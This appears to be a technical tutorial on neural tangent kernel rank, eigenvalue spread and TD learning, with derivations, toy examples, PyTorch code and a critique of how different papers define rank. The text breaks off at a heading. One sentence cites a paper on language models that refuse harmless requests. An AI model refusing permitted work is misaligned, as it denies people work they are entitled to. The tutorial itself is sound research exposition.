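# Neural tangent kernel rank and eigenvalue spread: what they show about training, and their limits in reinforcement learning

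## What the neural tangent kernel says about a training step

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs to a neural network that measures how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how very wide networks learn. Researchers have since applied it to ordinary networks too. They compute it for every pair of inputs in a batch to form a table, the kernel matrix, and use the matrix's rank and eigenvalues as signs of how fast and stably the network learns, whether it can treat inputs separately, and whether it has lost the ability to learn. These signs are hardest to rely on in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, because the data shift as the program improves and the network supplies part of its own training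 targets.

### Parameters, gradients and the kernel

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$. Here $x$ is the input, an image for instance, and $\theta$ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows with the mismatch between predictions and targets. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, lists for each parameter how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little the other way,

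$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far.

The network's output has a gradient as well. $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how sensitive the prediction on $x$ is to each parameter, and the kernel is the inner product of two such lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up):

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The kernel entry for two inputs is large when their predictions depend on the same parameters in the same direction. It is zero when the predictions depend on different parameters or when the contributions from shared parameters cancel. It is negative when a gradient step that raises one prediction lowers the other.

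For a batch of $n$ inputs, these values form an $n\times n$ matrix $K$. An eigenvector of $K$ is a vector $v$ that $K$ only scales, so that $Kv=\lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Since every entry of $K$ is an inner product of gradients, $K$ is symmetric, with $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors and no negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so it can be read as a pattern of changes in the predictions, such as all of them rising together, or the first rising and the second falling.

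### From a step in the parameters to a change in the predictions

Write $f$ for the vector of the network's $n$ outputs on the batch, and stack the $n$ output gradients as the rows of a matrix $J$, so that $K = JJ^\top$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, with entries $g_i = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial f(x_i)$. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = J^\top g$, and one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

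$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,J^\top g.$$

Now linearise. Near its current parameters the network behaves like its tangent, the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x;\theta+\Delta\theta) = f(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta + \text{a remainder of order } \|\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

Inserting the step into the expansion, for all $n$ inputs at once, gives

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,K\,g.$$

A training step changes the predictions on the batch by approximately minus the learning rate $\eta$, times the kernel matrix, times the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the outputs. The same rule applies to an input $x$ outside the batch, $\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,g_i$, which is how training on some inputs disturbs or improves predictions on others.

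A toy model with three parameters shows the formula at work. Let $f(x_1)=\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $f(x_2)=\theta_2+\theta_3$. The output gradients are $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the prediction on $x_1$ is too high by 1, the prediction on $x_2$ is exactly right, and we take a gradient step with $\eta=0.1$ on half the summed squared error. Then $g=(1,0)$ and $\Delta f=(-0.2,-0.1)$. The step improves the first prediction but makes the second too low by 0.1, because both predictions depend on $\theta_2$.

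In the toy model the formula is exact, since the outputs are linear in the parameters. In a real network, the gap between the predicted and actual change shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving $\eta$ should cut it to about a quarter. Checking this takes little compute and helps show whether a given step is small enough. Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise, have kinks where the derivative does not exist, and a step that crosses many of them adds to the error. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each parameter's step separately and carries over some momentum from earlier steps, so $K$ alone describes an Adam step only roughly.

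A network with $c$ outputs per input has a $cn\times cn$ kernel matrix, with a $c\times c$ block for each pair of inputs. Papers differ in whether they sum the loss over the dataset or average it. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses the sum in its equations, while Jacot and colleagues use the average, which adds a factor of $1/n$. Comparing raw eigenvalues across papers requires checking which convention each one uses, but ratios of eigenvalues are the same under both.

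### Squared loss: each pattern of error shrinks at its own rate

With the loss $\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ and fixed targets $y$, the gradient $g$ is simply the error $e=f-y$. The update formula becomes

$$e' \approx (I-\eta K)\,e.$$

Each prediction's error now depends on all the others. Eigenvectors untangle this. Write the error as a sum of eigenvectors, $e=\sum_i c_i v_i$, and because $K$ only stretches each $v_i$, the coefficients no longer interact:

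$$c_i' \approx (1-\eta\lambda_i)\,c_i.$$

If the kernel stays the same for $t$ steps, the $i$-th part of the error is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps, in which the factor is $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. The spread of the eigenvalues determines how large $\eta$ can safely be and how long the slow parts take to shrink.

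The toy matrix has eigenvalue 3 for the pattern $(1,1)$, where both outputs move together, and eigenvalue 1 for $(1,-1)$, where they move in opposite directions. The initial error $(1,0)$ is the sum of half of each pattern. One step multiplies the shared part by 0.7 and the difference by 0.9, which gives $(0.8,-0.1)$, as before. After ten steps, about 3% of the shared part and 35% of the difference remain, so the model learns what the two inputs have in common faster than what distinguishes them.

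If the two gradients were identical, the difference would have eigenvalue 0 and a factor of exactly 1, so training on that batch would never change it as long as the kernel stayed the same. People care about the rank of $K$ because of zero and near-zero eigenvalues.

Jacot and colleagues tested the decomposition on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. For 512 digits and a network with layers 10,000 units wide, the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first is about forty times the second, and its eigenvector is almost constant, so moving along it raises or lowers all the outputs together. They then chose targets that differed from the network's initial outputs only along the second eigenvector. In theory, the outputs should then move to the targets in a straight line, at a rate set by the second eigenvalue. They trained networks of width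 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks followed the line and the predicted curve more closely. The narrower ones reached the targets sooner, which Jacot and colleagues attribute to the kernel growing during training.

They also report a result that calls for caution about absolute eigenvalues. Their networks multiply the bias terms (constants added at each unit) by 0.1. Changing this factor to 1 made the gap between the first two eigenvalues about ten times bigger, even though the data and the set of functions the network could represent stayed the same.

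### The infinite-width theorem

Everything so far concerns one step, or several steps assuming $K$ stays constant. In general $K$ changes during training, because it is built from gradients that depend on the parameters being trained. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel in three lines, then lists why it looks intractable: it is a sum over every parameter, it changes along the training path, and it depends on the random initialization.

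Jacot and colleagues proved that the last two difficulties disappear when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. The kernel is random at initialisation because the starting parameters are random, but their first theorem shows that as the widths grow it converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. Their second theorem shows that, in the same limit, the kernel stays equal to this function throughout any finite period of training. They assume the following.

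- The network is fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from all units of the layer before.
- Each weighted sum carries a factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width of the layer that feeds it, and all parameters start as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The nonlinearity has a bounded slope and, for the second theorem, a bounded second derivative. ReLU fails the second condition. The authors believe the proof can do without it, and they use ReLU in their own experiments.
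- The widths go to infinity one layer after another, while the dataset stays finite.
- Training is gradient flow, and the total training signal, added up over time, stays bounded.

The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ is the main reason that the kernel, in the limit of large $m$, is deterministic at initialisation and stays constant during training. At initialisation, each kernel value is an average over many random units, so its randomness disappears in the limit by the law of large numbers. During training, each hidden unit's activation changes by order $1/\sqrt{m}$. The last layer's weights contribute $m$ terms to the kernel, each of which changes by order $m^{-3/2}$, so their sum changes by order $m^{-1/2}$, which vanishes in the limit. A similar calculation applies to the earlier layers. The output still changes by a finite amount because the small effects of many parameters add up in the same direction.

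Lee and colleagues brought the result closer to practice. For squared loss, they let all the hidden layers share a width $m$ that grows, and they allow ordinary discrete steps, provided the learning rate is below a threshold and the limiting kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue. With probability close to 1, the network's outputs then stay within order $1/\sqrt{m}$ of those of its linearised version throughout training. They also show that the result holds in the standard parameterisation, where the initial variance of the weights replaces the explicit factor.

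In their experiments, the kernel matrix of the actual finite network at the start of training (the empirical kernel) predicted the course of training better than the infinite-width kernel did. A wide network's kernel at initialisation differed from the infinite-width limit by more than it changed during training. They also found that the linear approximation gets worse as the dataset grows, and that extra width can compensate for this.

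With a constant kernel, training a network becomes kernel regression, a convex problem with a known solution. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), this linearisation gives exact training dynamics and guarantees that gradient descent converges. The guarantees require every eigenvalue to be positive, which Jacot and colleagues prove for distinct inputs of unit length and any network with a hidden layer and a non-polynomial nonlinearity. However, a constant kernel prevents the network from learning better internal features. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* criticise this because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how training proceeds.

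### What does not depend on the theorem

The update formula $\Delta f\approx-\eta Kg$ follows from calculus and doesn't depend on the theorem, and much of the confusion about the NTK comes from conflating the two. The formula holds to first order for any differentiable network, at any width and any point in training, as long as $K$ is computed from the network's current parameters.

Researchers use the kernel well outside the wide-network setting. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses it to follow how a classifier's training step on one example shifts the predicted probabilities on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, writes the change in the log-probabilities of a model's first word as a product of three matrices plus an explicit second-order remainder. The left matrix converts changes in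 raw outputs into changes in log-probability, the middle one is the empirical kernel, and the right one is the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw outputs. This expression does not require the language model to be infinitely wide.

The theorem is needed for extrapolation, such as using the current eigenvalues to predict the error after ten thousand more steps. For a finite network, that prediction is justified only if someone has checked that the kernel stays nearly constant. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a particle-physics application, recomputes the empirical kernel at selected stages of training and treats each one as a description of the network near that stage. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on an assumption weaker than a constant kernel for large models, that the relative influence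 of one input on another stays roughly stable even though the kernel evolves.

When a paper reports that a trained network's kernel matrix has lost rank, it means that the next training step will barely change certain patterns of output on the batch used to compute the matrix. Any claim about longer training needs a further argument.

### Reinforcement learning terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$ according to its policy, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma=0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is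 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards under its policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. In all but small problems, a neural network has to estimate these values, and researchers measure this network's kernel.

Nobody hands the network correct values to imitate. It could wait until the end of each episode and use the rewards that actually arrived, but the sum of many random rewards is very noisy. Temporal-difference (TD) learning takes a short cut and builds a target from one observed reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. The TD error is the gap between this target and the current prediction:

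$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

The update moves the parameters by $\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta V(s)$. Using estimates to improve estimates is called bootstrapping. In Q-learning, which estimates the values of the best possible policy, the target is $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.

Murphy's overview works through a small example in which the values are stored in a table rather than a network. Three states are in a row, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the lower end, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. All estimates start at zero. After the first episode, only the state next to the reward has a non-zero value, which is 1. After the second, its neighbour has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the far state has a value of 0.81. Correct information spreads backwards one state at a time, and errors spread the same way.

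Two devices recur throughout the literature, both from the deep Q-network (DQN), which made this approach famous on Atari games. A replay buffer stores past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, and training draws random batches from it. The agent can then use each experience many times, and the examples in a batch are less alike than consecutive moments of play. But the buffer holds transitions from older policies, so the data are off-policy, meaning that their distribution differs from the one the policy under evaluation would produce. A target network is a second copy of the value network that computes the targets. The algorithm either keeps this copy frozen and periodically replaces its parameters with the current ones, or updates them as a slow moving average of the current ones.

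A TD step is not gradient descent on any fixed loss, because it treats the target as a constant even though the target depends on the same parameters. The kernel formula survives this. Its derivation used only the fact that the parameters move by $J^\top$ times some vector, and here that vector is the list of TD errors, so for a batch of transitions

$$\Delta V\approx \eta\,K\,\delta.$$

There is no longer a minus sign because $\delta$ is the target minus the prediction. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derive this for Q-learning in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, using the same Taylor expansion and weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the replay buffer.

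The eigenvector decomposition, however, assumes fixed targets, and a TD step changes both the predictions and the targets. A target network keeps the targets fixed until its frozen copy is updated. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, use this to extend the constant-kernel result to TD learning with frozen targets and changing batches, for infinitely wide networks in deterministic environments. They also require the total training signal to stay bounded. This holds automatically for squared loss with fixed targets, since the error only falls, but it is a substantial assumption over a long run of TD learning, where the targets keep changing and value estimates can grow without limit.

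## Compute the kernel matrix and choose a definition of rank

The update formula $\Delta f\approx-\eta Kg$ holds for any choice of network, inputs and outputs used to compute $K$. A reported rank therefore means little unless the paper also states those choices and how it counted the eigenvalues.

### Choose what to differentiate

The first choice is which network to measure. Many reinforcement learning agents have two, a critic that estimates values and a policy network that picks actions. The critic's kernel describes how a training step changes the value estimates, and the policy's kernel describes how a step changes the preferences among actions. One kernel can have eigenvalues near zero while the other has none. If the two networks share their early layers, a step on the critic's loss also changes the policy, an effect that neither kernel captures on its own. A DQN agent has only a Q-network,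 and the measurement should use its current copy, not the frozen target copy.

The next step is to choose the inputs, typically a few hundred states from the replay buffer, recent episodes or a fixed saved set. This choice matters more than people tend to assume, and sampling is discussed separately below.

The next step is to choose which network output to use. A network for $V(s)$ has only one, while a Q-network has one per action. For a Q-network, the natural choice is the output for the action the agent took, because Q-learning updates only that one. Each row of the matrix then corresponds to a state-action pair. For a policy with finitely many actions, one can use either the raw scores (logits) or the log-probability of the action taken, and the two give different kernels. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of a logit kernel describes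 changes that don't affect behaviour.

The last choice is which parameters to include, and the default is all trainable parameters. Each kernel entry is an inner product of gradients, which is a sum over parameters, so the kernel matrix is a sum of one matrix per layer, $K=\sum_l K_l$. No $K_l$ has a negative eigenvalue, so leaving out a layer can lower the eigenvalues and exact rank of $K$ but never raise them. Saving each $K_l$ separately takes almost no extra work and shows which layers the rank comes from.

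### From gradients to eigenvalues

For a critic with one output, the whole calculation fits in a few lines of PyTorch:

```python
from torch.func import functional_call, grad, vmap

params = {k: p.detach() for k, p in critic.named_parameters()}

def value(params, s):
    return functional_call(critic, params, (s[None],)).squeeze()

grads = vmap(grad(value), in_dims=(None, 0))(params, states)
K = sum(g.flatten(1).double() @ g.flatten(1).double().T
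        for g in grads.values())
eigenvalues = torch.linalg.eigvalsh(K)
```

`vmap` computes a separate gradient for each state. An ordinary backward pass on the batch would return only the sum of these gradients, which is not enough to compute $K$. Dropout should be off and batch normalisation should be in evaluation mode, because otherwise a state's gradient depends on random masks or on the other states in the batch.

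The gradients take up far more memory than the kernel matrix $K$. With 256 states and 2 million parameters, the gradient matrix $J$ needs about 2 gigabytes in single precision, while $K$ has only 65,536 entries. Computing $K$ one layer at a time avoids storing all of $J$ at once.

In a fully connected layer, the calculation has a shortcut. Let $a$ be the activations entering the layer and $\delta$ the sensitivity of the network's output to the layer's weighted sums. The gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product $\delta a^\top$, and the inner product of two such gradients factorises:

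$$K_l(x,x')=(a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

For a layer of width $w$, this takes about $2w$ multiplications instead of $w^2$. In *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) generalise this kind of shortcut into a method they call structured derivatives. On ten-layer ReLU networks, it handled layers up to eight times wider than the other methods could before running out of memory. They also analyse a method that multiplies $K$ by one vector at a time, which helps when the network has many outputs and the batch has one or a few inputs. Both methods are available in their Neural Tangents library for JAX.

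Some papers divide each entry by the lengths of the two gradients, $K_{ij}/\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. This doesn't change the exact rank, provided no gradient is zero, but it can change the eigenvalues. For example, if two inputs have perpendicular gradients of length 10 and 1, the raw eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and after normalisation both are 1. The cosines show whether the gradients point in different directions, but only the raw matrix shows that the second prediction moves a hundred times more slowly than the first for the same error. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive constant doesn't change the condition number or the relative measures of rank.

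### Vector outputs and large networks

The full $cn\times cn$ matrix for CIFAR-10, which has $n=50{,}000$ training images and $c=10$ classes, would take over 1.8 terabytes in double precision, according to Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland's *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022). Most researchers compute an $n\times n$ matrix instead by differentiating a single scalar, either one logit or the sum of all the logits divided by $\sqrt{c}$.

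Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pair of inputs, the relative error of the summed version at initialisation shrinks like one over the square root of the width. They prove the same for the largest eigenvalue but not for the smallest. They also compared the full and approximate matrices on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for four architectures, at five points over 200 epochs of training. Wider networks generally gave closer agreement. But for a plain convolutional network, the true smallest eigenvalue was close to zero while the approximate one stayed above 0.001, so checking for rank collapse with the approximation would have missed a nearly singular matrix.

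These shortcuts are still used. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) notes that the summed version also works at pretrained weights, but the evidence concerns kernel regression predictions, which can be accurate even when the smallest eigenvalues are wrong. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports kernel rank for a network with one output but omits it for a ten-class network, on the grounds that the two are not directly comparable. A Q-network avoids this problem if each row uses only the action taken.

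For language models, the kernel matrix takes too much computation even for one input. *Spectral Reach* (2026) counts one backward pass per output, and the number of outputs is the vocabulary size times the sequence length. A 50,000-token vocabulary and a 1,000-token text therefore require 50 million passes.

The way round this is never to form the matrix. Since $Kv=J(J^\top v)$, one backward pass and one forward-mode pass multiply $K$ by any vector $v$. If $\xi$ is a random vector whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then

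$$\mathbb{E}[\xi^\top K\xi]=\sum_i\lambda_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\|K\xi\|^2\big]=\sum_i\lambda_i^2,$$

so averaging over a handful of random vectors estimates both the trace and the sum of squared eigenvalues. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gets both from the same products. The first estimate is Hutchinson's method, whose cost grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, reduce this to $1/\varepsilon$ by first making a low-rank approximation of the matrix and using random vectors only for what is left. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) describes software that combines Hutch++ with estimates of the leading singular directions.

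None of these methods recovers the small eigenvalues, because a matrix with a hundred zero eigenvalues can have almost the same trace and sum of squares as one with none. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) similarly notes that a method that estimates only the trace cannot be used to reconstruct the matrix. For a very large network, it is therefore practical to compute a measure dominated by the large eigenvalues, but usually not the exact rank or the condition number.

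### One spectrum, several ranks

Suppose a batch of four states gives kernel eigenvalues of 80, 15, 4 and 1. The singular values of the gradient matrix $J$ are their square roots, 8.94, 3.87, 2 and 1. Researchers compute ranks from either list, and the answers differ.

| Definition | Rule | Kernel matrix | Gradient matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of non-zero values | 4 | 4 |
| Threshold rank | Number of values above a cut-off, here 10% of the largest | 2 | 4 |
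| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the values, after dividing them by their sum | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Energy rank | Fewest leading values that hold 99% of the summed squares | 2 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | Square of the sum, divided by the sum of squares | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stable rank | Sum of squares, divided by the largest square | 1.04 | 1.25 |

The effective rank of the kernel uses each eigenvalue's share of the trace, $p=(0.80,\,0.15,\,0.04,\,0.01)$. The entropy of these shares, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is 0.638, so the effective rank is $e^{0.638}\approx1.9$. It would be 4 if all four eigenvalues were equal. The energy rank uses the squared eigenvalues, which are 6,400, 225, 16 and 1. The first holds 96.4% of the total and the first two hold 99.7%, so the energy rank is 2. The stable rank of the gradient matrix is the trace of the kernel divided by its largest eigenvalue, $100/80=1.25$,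 and the stable rank quoted for the kernel in papers is often this number.

Squaring the singular values exaggerates the differences between them, so every measure except the exact rank is lower on the kernel than on the gradients. For the same network and batch, one paper can report an effective rank of 1.9 from the kernel and another can report 3.0 from the gradients.

Names are no guide either. Klein, Miklautz and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three rival definitions for the rank of a network's features. The most widely used one takes the fewest singular values that hold 99% of their plain sum, without squaring. On the kernel eigenvalues above it gives 3, because the first three add up to exactly 99 out of 100. The benchmark library of Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, calls the same measure "stable rank" and requires more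 than 99%, which gives 4. The entropy-based definition in Klein and colleagues' list leaves out the exponential, so it would give 0.64 where others give 1.9. And what Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, calls effective rank is the participation ratio. (The introductory example there contains a slip. Eigenvalues of 10 and five 1s give $15^2/105\approx2.1$, not 1.05.)

The smooth measures change little when a small eigenvalue falls to zero. If the smallest eigenvalue in the example drops from 1 to 0, training can no longer change one of the four output patterns, to first order, but the effective rank only falls from 1.89 to 1.80. The exact rank drops by one, but it would also count an eigenvalue of $10^{-9}$ as non-zero, although no realistic amount of training would change the output along the corresponding pattern.

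A threshold can deal with both problems if there is a reason for where it sits. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, derive theirs from the training budget. With a constant kernel and squared loss, $T$ steps multiply the error along an eigenvector by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. Requiring this factor to be at most $\gamma$ gives

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma^{1/T}}{\eta}\ \approx\ \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta T}.$$

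With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 steps and a required tenfold reduction, the cut-off is about 2.3, and three of the four eigenvalues exceed it. With 1,000 steps, all four do. This is the only definition here that ties the count to learning, though it assumes plain gradient descent, fixed targets and a constant kernel. An absolute cut-off chosen without reference to training is hard to defend, because rescaling the network's output changes the count.

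### Rank also depends on the batch and on rounding

For scalar outputs, the rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of inputs or the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues measure kernel rank on 10,000 inputs for a network with two hidden layers of five units, so the number of parameters sets the limit. When there are fewer parameters than inputs, decomposing the smaller matrix $J^\top J$ takes less computation and gives the same non-zero eigenvalues. In most deep reinforcement learning, the batch size sets the limit, so a rank of 200 is close to the maximum for 256 states but far below it for 2,048.

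Near-duplicate inputs lower the rank in any network that responds to them similarly. The two-input model from earlier had the kernel matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Replace the second input with a near copy of the first, such that the cosine between their gradients is 0.99, and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1.98\\1.98&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3.98 and 0.02. The condition number goes from 3 to 199 and the effective rank from 1.75 to 1.03, and the parameters have not changed at all. Consecutive frames of a game are near copies of each other. An agent that settles into a routine fills its buffer with similar states, and kernel rank can follow the variety of states on offer, as it follows room size in MiniGrid, a family of grid-world tasks.

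Using a fixed set of probe states removes this confound, but the agent may eventually stop visiting those states. A better check is to take two checkpoints and the batch collected around each, then compute the rank for all four combinations of network and batch. If the new network has a lower rank than the old one on both batches, the change in the network lowered the rank. If both networks have a lower rank on the new batch than on the old one, the change in the data lowered it. Repeating each measurement on several random batches shows how large a difference must be to exceed sampling noise.

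How strongly batch size matters depends on the definition. Shukla shows that at initialisation the participation ratio tends to a constant as independent inputs are added:

$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\ \to\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[k(x,x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')^2]}.$$

The participation ratio is the squared trace of the kernel matrix divided by the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The trace is a sum of $n$ diagonal entries, and the sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all $n^2$ squared entries, so the numerator and denominator both grow like $n^2$. This makes the ratio easy to compare across batch sizes. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, it stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 from 1,000 to 50,000 images. If all gradients had the same length, a ratio of 1.15 would correspond to a typical cosine of about 0.93 between the gradients of two images, so one shared direction dominates.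 The ratio therefore gives little information about the other 49,999 eigenvalues of the 50,000-image kernel.

Shukla's figures come from random samples of kernel entries, and each entry is a randomised estimate. The paper claims that its estimate of the sum of squares is unbiased, but squaring a noisy number adds its variance on average. This makes the denominator too large and the ratio too small. Multiplying two independent estimates of each entry, instead of squaring one, would fix this.

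Rounding makes the smallest computed eigenvalues unreliable. Single precision carries about seven significant digits and double precision about sixteen, so eigenvalues more than about seven or sixteen orders of magnitude below the largest are noise, and some may come out negative. NumPy's rank function ignores values below the matrix dimension times the machine precision times the largest value. For a $256\times256$ kernel, the cut-off is $3\times10^{-5}$ of the largest eigenvalue in single precision and $6\times10^{-14}$ in double, so the "exact" rank can change with the number format. Storing $K$ in double precision helps, but it cannot restore digits lost when the gradients were computed in single precision.

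### Feature rank measures the last layer's share

Many papers on plasticity report feature rank, the rank of the matrix $\Phi$ whose rows are the last hidden layer's activations on each input. Its relation to kernel rank follows from the factorised formula. Suppose the output is $f(x)=v\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector and $v$ the output weights. The gradient with respect to $v$ is just $\phi(x)$, so the last layer contributes $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ to the kernel, and over the whole batch

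$$K=\Phi\Phi^\top+\sum_{\text{earlier layers}}K_l.$$

An output bias adds 1 to every entry of the kernel matrix. The activation Gram matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is the kernel when only the output weights are trained. The other terms in the full kernel have no negative eigenvalues, so the kernel's exact rank is at least the exact feature rank, and it can be much higher. For example, a network with a single unit in its last hidden layer has a feature rank of at most 1, but changing the weights in its earlier layers may still adjust the output on hundreds of inputs separately.

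The ordering can fail for effective rank. If the activation Gram matrix is the identity, its effective rank is $n$, but adding an earlier-layer term with one huge eigenvalue brings the total's effective rank close to 1. The total equals the activation Gram matrix when the output weights are all zero, because then changing the earlier layers doesn't affect the output. Wang and colleagues use this special case in their proofs.

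*Path-Coordinated Continual Learning with Neural Tangent Kernel-Justified Plasticity* (Shit, 2025) defines the empirical kernel correctly but in general substitutes the feature Gram matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top$ for it, then counts eigenvalues above 1% of the largest. The paper treats a condition number above $10^{11}$ as a warning that learning is about to fail and one above $10^{24}$ as catastrophic failure. Both thresholds describe only the last hidden layer's features, because the calculation omits the other layers' contributions to the kernel. The $10^{24}$ threshold is also more than a hundred million times the largest condition number that double precision can resolve. Whenever a batch has more inputs than the last hidden layer has units, $\Phi\Phi^\top$ has eigenvalues of exactly zero, so any finite condition number the software returns is the result of rounding.

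### Loss gradients and curvature

The kernel uses gradients of the output, and its entries do not depend on the targets. A close relative uses gradients of the loss on each input. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, compute the cosines between these and call the resulting table the gradient covariance, although they do not subtract a mean. Klein and colleagues describe the empirical kernel as the unnormalised version of this table, which is wrong. For one output, the loss gradient on input $i$ is $g_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, so the unnormalised table has entries

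$$g_i\,K_{ij}\,g_j.$$

If the network already predicts an input perfectly, $g_i=0$ and that input's row and column are zero. The rank of this matrix can therefore fall just because the network has fitted the data.

Dividing by the gradient lengths removes the size of each $g_i$ but keeps its sign. For a one-output network, the cosine table then has exactly the same eigenvalues as the normalised kernel, as long as no $g_i$ is zero. With several outputs, the eigenvalues no longer match. Even with one output, individual entries can differ in sign. Suppose two states have similar output gradients, and the critic overestimates one and underestimates the other. Their kernel entry is positive, but their loss gradients point in opposite directions, so their cosine is negative.

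Curvature matrices have one row and one column per parameter and describe how the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a loss summed over the batch, it splits into two parts:

$$H=J^\top CJ+\sum_i g_i\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i).$$

Here $C$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Prakash and colleagues point out that it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $C^{1/2}KC^{1/2}$, which is the kernel weighted by these second derivatives. When the loss is half the squared error, $C$ is the identity, so the Gauss-Newton matrix and the kernel have the same non-zero eigenvalues and therefore the same rank.

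With other losses, the kernel and Gauss-Newton eigenvalues differ. In two-class classification with logistic loss, the entry of $C$ for an input is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so it is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. As a classifier grows confident, its Gauss-Newton eigenvalues can therefore fall 25-fold while the kernel stays the same. The same is true of critics that predict a distribution over returns and train with cross-entropy.

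The second part of the Hessian is zero when the network fits every target or is linear in its parameters. Otherwise it can add directions that the kernel lacks and make eigenvalues negative, so Hessian rank and kernel rank can differ. Papers also estimate Hessian rank in ways that change its meaning. For their ten-class network, Wang and colleagues take the gradients of the loss on 128 examples, form the $128\times128$ matrix of inner products and report its energy rank as that of the Hessian. This estimate cannot exceed 128, even if the network has more directions of curvature.

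## What eigenvalue spread says about speed and step size

When the kernel and the targets stay fixed, the eigenvalues of $K$ determine how large a gradient step can safely be and how many steps it takes to reduce each part of the error. Both results follow from the factor $1-\eta\lambda_i$ derived earlier for plain gradient descent on half the summed squared errors.

### Step size and training time

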